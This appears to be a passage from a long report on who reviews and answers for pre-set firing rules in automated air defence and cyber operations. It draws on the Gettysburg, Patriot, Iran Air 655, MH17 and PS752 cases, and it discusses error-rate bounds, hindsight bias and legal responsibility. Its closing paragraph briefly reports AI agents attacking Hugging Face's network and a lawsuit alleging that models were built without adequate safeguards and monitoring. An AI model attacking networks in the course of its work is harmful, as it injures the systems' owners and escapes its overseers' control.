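The Army's review of the missed engagement at Port Shuaiba in March 2026 shows how much a review's usefulness depends on the reviewer's brief. According to The Straits Times, the Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to protect the six soldiers who died, although some sworn statements in the same report described shortcomings. The report contained little about what to improve. An official quoted in The Times of Israel's *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait* said the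 investigators were establishing facts and would have needed a different approach to look for wrongdoing. Major Stephen Ramsbottom, who survived the attack, has asked for an independent investigation, and several bereaved relatives complained about a lack of accountability in CBS News's *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*.

A review also needs a deadline, and probably two. Somebody should decide within hours whether the rule is safe to keep using, while a full account of the causes can take months. Japan's new cyber law requires officers to notify a commission promptly after urgent action. The early reviewer needs the power to suspend the rule, or she can only write a warning while other crews keep using it.

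Suspension carries its own risk, as the Air Force's restrictions on Patriot after White's death showed. A narrower order is usually better. After the Gettysburg's first shot, for instance, a reviewer might have forbidden firing at unidentified tracks near the carrier's landing path until the carrier confirmed by voice that all its jets had landed, and left the rest of the defence unchanged.

### What do 300 clean engagements prove?

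Suppose reviewers examine n engagements and find no mistakes. If each engagement has the same probability p of being wrong, and the engagements are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n

After 300 engagements without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. A rule that goes wrong in one of every hundred engagements on average would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 without an error.

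| Clean engagements | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(The table uses the exact equation, which gives slightly less than 3/n when n is small.)

The Patriot batteries in Iraq made 11 engagements in 30 days. At that pace, they would have needed more than two years to reach 300, even without a mistake. A busy firewall may block 300 connections in an afternoon, so its owner can learn about a bad rule far sooner. But if all 300 came from the same address, they are closer to one observation than to 300. Antena 3's *Un pilot kuweitian e cel care a doborât, de unul singur* (2026), which relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Kuwaiti forces had declared the F-15Es over Kuwait hostile when they appeared on radar. Because of this, the three shots at the jets may likewise count as one error.

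The bound also applies only to the mix of cases in the record. American ships made 150 radio challenges in the month before Flight 655 without shooting down an airliner, which suggests an upper bound of 2% on the error rate. However, only two of those challenges were to airliners, and two cases without an error allow an error rate for airliners of up to 78%.

War changes the conditions in which crews work. More friendly aircraft are in the air, crews are tired, equipment breaks and the enemy tries new tactics. By the end of 2024, American carrier groups had shot down hundreds of drones and missiles over the Red Sea. Suppose 300 of those engagements were clean, but only ten took place while friendly jets were landing and the ship's IFF was faulty. The upper bound on the error rate would be 1% across all 300 engagements but 26% in those conditions. Peacetime evidence is weaker still, since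 crews hardly ever fire at a real threat, and whoever designs an exercise also chooses what will go wrong in it.

Corrections also weaken the evidence from earlier engagements, which involved the system as it was before engineers changed the software or a commander changed the threshold. Some of that evidence will still apply, but a strict count of engagements starts again at zero. The Navy can therefore have good reasons to believe that the $55 million it spent made Aegis safer and still be unable to prove it from combat records for years.

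### Hindsight, and the mistakes nobody reviews

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to see it as more predictable than it was. The Gettysburg's investigators knew that the two tracks were friendly fighters when they judged the captain's decision against the "totality of information" available to him. They did acknowledge that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. But a captain who has lost track of the battle does not have that information neatly in front of him. Hawley made a similar objection to the proposed reprimand over White's death.

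Reviewers could test for this bias by showing the recorded screens to other experienced captains, mixed in with recordings from nights when the missiles were real, without saying which were which. If eight out of ten also fired at the F/A-18s, the main need would be to change the displays or the threshold, not the original captain. If only one did, blaming the original captain would be fairer. The published accounts of the investigation mention no such test.

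The other difficulty is selection, because people mostly review disasters. Counting lost aircraft gives one error by the Gettysburg that night, counting shots gives two, and counting friendly jets that the crew fired on or nearly fired on gives three. The last count is the most useful for estimating how often the crew misjudged a track.

A wrong engagement can go unnoticed if by luck it causes no harm. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea fired at an American MQ-9 drone by mistake, and Business Insider reports that the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The decision to fire was just as wrong as if they had hit. Smaller failures are even easier to overlook. The Gettysburg's IFF had been breaking down for weeks, and nobody properly reported this up the chain of command. A review of those breakdowns could have warned the ship's captain before any friendly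 jet was in danger.

Reviewers should examine every abort, every recommendation that an operator refused and every IFF failure during an attack, plus a random sample of engagements that drew no complaint. The random sample matters on networks too, because a customer who can't reach a website may give up without reporting the block.

### Can later review replace earlier judgement?

The best case for relying on review is that a supervisor can do little in six seconds, while a reviewer has days, recordings from several radars and is not under attack. What she learns improves every later decision, whereas a veto corrects only one. Corrections are also arriving faster. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who manages the Navy's ship combat systems, said three years of fighting had shortened the time between spotting a weakness and sending a fix to a ship at sea, Military Embedded Systems reported. A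 serious review is worth more than supervision by a bored operator who approves everything.

The argument that review afterwards can replace approval in advance is nearly right on a company's own network. Suppose a rule blocks 10,000 connections a day and 1% of the blocks are mistakes. That evening an analyst reviews the 100 mistaken blocks, lifts them and adjusts the rule, and the next day there are only ten mistakes.

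A missile battery with the same 1% error rate and 11 engagements a month would engage wrongly about once every nine months. Until then, its reviewers might have nothing to correct unless they were studying near misses. The first error could kill an aircrew, and improving the rule afterwards would not help them. A foreign government that has lost an aircraft may also decide how to respond long before the review is finished.

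Review cannot fully replace earlier judgement, even where the harm is small, because the reviewer needs a standard. She can't tell whether one wrong block in a hundred is acceptable unless somebody has decided what error rate to allow. That has to be decided before the engagement, or she will be setting the standard when she already knows who was harmed.

Wikoff's comments on the Gettysburg also concern what people should have done earlier. He wrote that an accurate assessment of the strike group's equipment and proficiency would have led to more questioning and better backup. The Navy could have made that assessment before the cruiser entered the Red Sea, when it could still repair her IFF or give the group more time to train together.

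## Who answers when a rule set in advance hits the wrong target?

Captain Hodges lost command of the Gettysburg a few weeks after his crew fired on two friendly jets. A navy can remove a captain on its own judgement, without proving that he committed a crime. Sending someone to prison, making a government pay and forcing a minister to resign each require different evidence, and an honest mistake is a better excuse in some of these cases than in others.

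### Five ways to answer

| Form | Who answers | What someone must show | How far an honest mistake excuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal guilt | A person | A prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, beyond reasonable doubt | Usually completely, for war crimes |
| Military discipline | A member of the armed forces | A broken order or careless work | Only if the mistake was reasonable |
| State responsibility | A government | That the act was the state's and breached its obligations | Depends on the obligation |
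| Compensation | A government, company or insurer | Legal liability, or nothing if the payment is voluntary | Seldom prevents payment |
| Political accountability | Ministers and senior officials | Whatever parliament, voters or their own leader find convincing | Depends on the audience |

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge for a war crime. A commander who sincerely mistook an airliner for a bomber did not intend to attack civilians, so his mistake excuses him under the statute even if it was careless. Military discipline is stricter, and American military law, for instance, punishes negligent dereliction of duty.

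Under the International Law Commission's articles, a government is responsible for what its soldiers do on duty, even when they disobey orders. Iran could convict the Tehran operator for firing without permission, but it would still be responsible to other countries for what he did.

### What must planners and commanders do?

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, counts violence against an enemy as an attack "whether in offence or in defence", so it covers firing an interceptor at an aircraft. Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to:

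- do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian;
- choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum;
- refrain from an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain;
- cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

The article requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in fighting at sea or in the air. Whoever writes an engagement threshold can't verify a target that hasn't appeared yet, but can check that the criteria separate missiles from the civil aircraft in the area and that somebody will be able to switch the rule off.

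The protocol would not have settled every case. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, although the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law. It also applies only in armed conflict. Because these articles protect civilians, the Patriot crews who killed allied airmen by mistake in 2003 did not breach them.

Under *command responsibility*, a superior is responsible for subordinates' crimes that he failed to prevent or punish. Article 87 of the protocol requires commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control and to report any that occur. Under Article 86, a superior is responsible if he knew, or had information from which he should have concluded, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures against it. The Rome Statute also covers a military commander who should have known. It covers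 a civilian superior, such as a minister, only if he knew or consciously disregarded clear information.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, cites Articles 86 and 87 as the legal basis for reviewing strikes on targets that an AI system recommended. In its hypothetical case, a commander has ninety seconds to decide on a recommendation from an ally's model with a stated confidence of 0.94, and there is no published Australian standard for judging her decision.

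But command responsibility requires a subordinate who committed a breach. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, points out that a machine has no guilty mind. An operator who honestly misjudges a target usually hasn't committed a crime either. The doctrine therefore seldom applies to superiors in the cases where people most want to use it.

### A colonel, a captain, a sergeant and a company

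Suppose that in March a colonel sets the firing criteria for an air defence battery at a port. The battery may fire at anything that approaches from the sea below 3,000 metres, faster than 150 metres per second, and without transmitting a friendly code. One night in June, a captain switches the battery to automatic after a missile warning. A business jet that has lost all electrical power descends towards the local airport and meets the criteria. A sergeant has six seconds to veto the engagement but doesn't, and the battery shoots down the jet, killing six people.

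The colonel planned the attack in the sense of Article 57, so the main issue is whether she checked the rule against civil traffic. If she never asked about the airport, she probably breached her duty, and a disciplinary board could say so. A criminal court would find it harder to convict her, because she wanted to stop missiles. Under the Rome Statute, she could intend a result without wanting it if she knew it would happen "in the ordinary course of events". That would hardly cover a rule that hit one jet in several years, but it might cover one that powerless aircraft on a busy approach would trigger every week. Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", which the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal read as including recklessness, so a colonel who ignored a written warning about the airport would be at greater risk of conviction.

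The captain chose the night and had newer information than the colonel. If the control tower had told him about a jet in trouble and he left the battery in automatic mode, he failed in his duty to suspend the attack. If nobody told him, he acted on a real missile warning under a rule his superior had approved.

The sergeant only failed to act. That would be criminal if he recognised the jet, had time to stop the missile and let it continue. He had six seconds and his screen showed the jet as a missile, so he has a good defence. If he had been asleep, his defence before a disciplinary board would be weaker.

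The company's engineers are outside the chain of command. A prosecutor would have to show that they knowingly helped someone commit a crime, and lawsuits by victims' relatives may also fail. Some relatives of the passengers on Iran Air 655 sued the United States and several companies that had helped build Aegis. An American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the law bars claims against the government that arise from combat, and the court extended that protection to the companies.

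So all four may be innocent of any crime, and the colonel is the only one whose possible fault lay in the rule itself.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she can predict and control it well enough.
2. Some machines learn while in use, and come to follow rules that nobody wrote.
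3. Neither the makers nor the operators can predict or control such a machine well enough.
4. So it is unfair to hold any of them responsible, and nobody else is left.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied this to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007) and added the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He then rejected each candidate for that role. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could choose wrongly, and its later choices go beyond what they designed. The commanding officer did not pick the target. The machine can't be punished because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

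Matthias's second step does not apply to most of the air defences in this history. In 2003, for example, Patriot applied written criteria that the Tornado met. Someone could have read those criteria beforehand and asked which friendly aircraft would also meet them.

A more general reply is that prior authorisation is a human decision, and whoever made it can answer for it. *Warfare* similarly argues that a person who decides to use a weapon may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon, but concedes that blaming the person can seem unfair when the machine does something unpredictable.

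Suppose no aircraft of the business jet's type had lost all its power in twenty years, so the colonel could not have foreseen this case. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for legal controls on AI agents, cites a principle of civil negligence law that people can be liable if they could have foreseen the kind of harm, even if not the precise way it happened. The colonel could have foreseen that a civil aircraft would sometimes be unable to identify itself, so by that standard she has to answer for the rule.

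Applied too broadly, though, the principle would condemn every commander who authorises automated engagements. Even a rule with a 1% error rate will probably go wrong at least once in 300 engagements, and anyone can foresee that. It would be absurd to blame a commander for switching on a defence that saves a city merely because she knew it would probably make a mistake one day. Foreseeability is a good reason to make her explain the rule, but she deserves blame only if the risk was unreasonable. She can defend the risk by showing what error rate she accepted, which alternatives she considered and how she tried to reduce the errors.

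A contractor might install an update that overstates every aircraft's speed, after the colonel has made all the right checks. If the contractor knew about the fault, it should be held responsible. If nobody could have known, no individual deserves blame, although the state can still compensate the victims' families. Sparrow would call that a gap in responsibility, but people accept such a gap when a well-inspected bridge collapses. The gap is much less acceptable if the weapon keeps learning after the colonel approves it, because she then can't say what she has authorised and may be at fault for approving it.

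A more ordinary problem is that many people each contribute a little. The British board identified eight factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss. They involved people from software designers to route planners, and it is hard to call any one of those people the cause of two deaths. This probably explains the lack of accountability in 2003 better than anything about learning machines.

### The moral crumple zone

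A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the system's designers and managers.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that height stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them unprepared. Elish argues that the blame was out of proportion to the pilots' control, not that they did everything right.

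Her description fits the reprimand proposed over Nathan White's death because, according to Hawley, the tactical director never meant to launch the missile. It fits the Tehran operator less well because, although he was junior and his conviction was convenient for his superiors, he fired the missiles himself, according to every published account.

In the Tornado and Iran Air cases, the crews received almost no blame. The authorities cleared them, partly because they had followed the rules, and no one punished the people who had written those rules. A government can protect the people who set a threshold by clearing the crew and ending the inquiry there, as well as by blaming the crew.

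### Malaysia Airlines 17

On 17 July 2014 a missile from a Buk, a Russian-made mobile air defence system, shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court 17 November 2022 judgment* (2022) places the launch in a farm field held by separatists who were fighting the Ukrainian army. International investigators traced the launcher to a Russian brigade based in Kursk.

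Nobody has established who was in the crew that shot down MH17. The investigators had the names of three Russian officers who might have been crew members or their supervisors, but could not confirm their roles. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service's *JIT MH17* (2023) therefore could not establish why the crew fired, what their orders were or what information they had. Any engagement threshold they applied is also unknown.

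The court convicted three men of murder, in their absence, and sentenced them to life imprisonment. Sergey Dubinskiy, a separatist commander, had taken the initiative to bring in the launcher. Leonid Kharchenko had arranged its escort and guard. Igor Girkin was the separatists' highest military commander. The judges had no proof that he knew about this Buk beforehand, but they convicted him because he had the power to decide whether to deploy such a weapon, had accepted deaths in similar attacks and had tried to get the launcher away afterwards. They acquitted Oleg Pulatov, who knew the launcher was there, because nothing showed that he had contributed to its use.

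The judges thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but the presiding judge said that "such an error did not change the intent" (PBS, *Dutch court convicts 3 for 2014 downing of Flight MH17 over Ukraine*). This looks much harsher than the Rome Statute because the accused lacked *combatant immunity*, which protects a state's soldiers from prosecution for lawful acts of war. The court found that Russia had been directing the separatists, which made the conflict international. But Russia and the accused denied this, so the accused could not claim to be part of Russia's forces. Without immunity, shooting down a Ukrainian military aircraft would also have been murder. The judgment is therefore a poor precedent for punishing an honest mistake by a regular air defence crew.

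Prosecutors also reported strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved the separatists' request for heavier air defence, though they did not know whether the request mentioned a Buk. The evidence was not conclusive, and Putin had immunity as head of state. They opened no new prosecutions.

### What happened after the five cases

| Case | Who was punished | Who paid | What the state admitted | Time taken | Open in late 2026 |
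|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 | Nobody publicly known | The airline | That it fired, at an alleged spy plane | Admission within a week; recorders withheld until 1992 | Nothing known |
| Iran Air 655 | Nobody | The United States, without accepting liability | A mistake | 7½ years to a settlement | Nothing |
| Patriot, 2003 | Nobody known; an Army board proposed one reprimand | No public record of reparations | Mistaken identification | 14 months to the Tornado findings | Nothing known |
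| Malaysia Airlines 17 | Three separatist commanders, life in absentia | The Dutch state has borne costs; the court ordered the convicted men to pay | Nothing | 8 years to convictions, nearly 11 to the first ruling against Russia | Russia's appeal; reparations |
| Ukraine International 752 | Ten soldiers; the launcher's commander got the longest sentence | Iran offered $150,000 per family | "Human error" | 3 days to an admission, 3¼ years to sentences | Two cases between states, the ICAO dispute and a Canadian court challenge |

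General Kornukov, who had dismissed the question of whether Flight 007 was civilian, later commanded the Russian air force. The passengers' relatives could not sue the Soviet Union in American courts, so they sued the airline. In 1989 a jury found that its crew had committed wilful misconduct in navigating, which removed the treaty's damages limit of $75,000 per passenger.

After Iran Air 655, the American Secretary of Defense set aside a proposed letter of censure for one officer of the Vincennes, and Captain Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, with the United States agreeing to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians killed.

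The men convicted over Flight 17 together owe the relatives €16 million, according to Just Security's *Dutch court in life sentences Russia had overall control of forces*. None is known to have begun serving the Dutch sentence. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Cost to the Netherlands government of the flight MH17 disaster rises* (2025) puts the Dutch government's costs at more than €209 million, including some compensation to relatives and legal costs.

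The cases between states moved more slowly. ICAO's governing council ruled against Russia on 12 May 2025, the first time it had decided a dispute between states on the merits, according to ICAO (2025). In June it ordered Russia to negotiate reparations with Australia and the Netherlands. The Government of the Netherlands' *Russia responsible for downing of Flight MH17* reports that the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible that July, and found that Russia's denials and obstruction had added to the relatives' suffering.

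Russia appealed against the ICAO decision to the ICJ in September 2025. According to the American Society of International Law, Russia argues that the civil aviation treaty does not apply during armed conflict and that, even if it does, the council misjudged the evidence, the standard of proof and whether the act was Russia's. The Russian foreign ministry said in November 2026 that the ICAO decision was frozen and the court was considering the merits, according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), published by the Russian state agency Prime. Kommersant notes that the ICJ had rejected Ukraine's claims about Flight 17 in 2024. The judges in that case held that the treaty on financing terrorism covered money and not weapons, so they did not clear Russia of supplying the Buk.

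In April 2023, an Iranian military court sentenced ten members of the armed forces over the downing of Flight PS752. Human Rights Watch's *Iran court issues sentences downing Ukraine flight PS752* (2023) describes the trial as lacking any transparency. The launcher's commander received 13 years, of which ten are enforceable, and the others received one to three years. The judiciary accepted that the commander had wrongly believed the target was hostile, but this did not excuse him because he had also fired "contrary to orders", according to DW.

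Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom brought cases against Iran over Flight PS752 at both the ICJ and ICAO. Iran has appealed to the ICJ over whether ICAO may hear the case brought there, and the four governments filed their written answer on 27 March 2026, according to European Pravda. Families have also turned to Canadian courts. In 2024, an Ontario court held the Ukrainian airline liable for letting the flight leave without properly assessing the risk. Shahin Moghaddam, who lost his wife and son, and other plaintiffs won an Ontario judgment against Iran and senior officials. Moghaddam's challenge to the Canadian police's refusal to open a criminal investigation is now before the Federal Court, according to *Nobleton man releases “Untold Story” of Flight PS752* (Pavilons, 2026).

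### Has anyone who set a threshold answered for it?

Apparently, nobody in these five cases was held responsible for setting a rule in advance that hit the wrong target. Girkin comes closest, because the court held him responsible for a weapon he had the power to deploy or withhold. But the judges convicted him for his part in an armed campaign in which he had no immunity, and they did not examine any rule about which aircraft to shoot.

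The nine Iranians sentenced with the launcher's commander are harder to judge. Iran International's *Iran Sentences 10 Low Ranking Personnel Over Downing Of Ukrainian Airliner* (2023) describes them all as low-ranking, while IRNA (2023), Iran's state news agency, says they were officers at an air defence command. The published accounts don't show whether any of them helped to write that night's procedures. No member of the council that probably had the final say on closing the airspace is known to have been punished.

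Rules changed after some of these incidents. General Crist corrected the directive that labelled every track from Iran "assumed enemy", and the U.S. Army changed its Patriot training. Nobody is known to have lost a post for approving the earlier versions. The people who approved them had usually acted lawfully, months before, on advice from many others, and often outranked the investigators. An inquiry focused mainly on whether the crew obeyed the rules won't examine the decisions of those who approved them.

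A modest remedy would be for whoever approves a threshold to sign a dated record of the criteria, the error rate she accepts and the civil traffic she considered, and to sign again whenever conditions change. The Cove suggests a similar record for AI-recommended strikes, covering the model, its stated confidence and what people did to verify the target. Such a record would also protect a careful officer by showing what she knew before the engagement.

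### Secret and unattributed cyber operations

A shot-down airliner leaves wreckage, a passenger list and relatives who can hire lawyers, but when a government's software disables the wrong server, the owner may see only a fault. She can't sue or complain to her foreign ministry unless she learns that somebody disabled it, and a court would then need evidence that may exist only in the attacker's classified logs. The law of state responsibility still applies, but there may be no one able to invoke it.

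Article 57 covers attacks, meaning acts of violence, but many cyber operations interrupt a service without injuring anyone or breaking anything. An official who sets a threshold for such operations may therefore have narrower duties under the protocol than the colonel with the missile battery. The official may also be harder to identify, because these thresholds are usually secret.

The Dutch court refused combatant immunity partly because Russia denied any involvement. By the same reasoning, a government that disowns a cyber operation during a war could leave its operators open to prosecution as ordinary criminals. By contrast, if an American company disrupts a foreign server with the express permission required by the August 2026 memorandum, a written record of that permission would be strong evidence that the United States had authorised the act.

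Japan's law deals with part of the problem by normally requiring officers to notify the server's operator, who then knows whom to ask for an explanation. In a secret programme, an inspector or parliamentary committee with access to the logs would have to ask on the operator's behalf.

The attack on Hugging Face led California to sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. No court has ruled on the allegations, and the case differs from automated defence because the agents were attacking a network. But the state is suing over decisions that people made before the agents chose a target, and it can do so only because the two companies shared information and published what they found.
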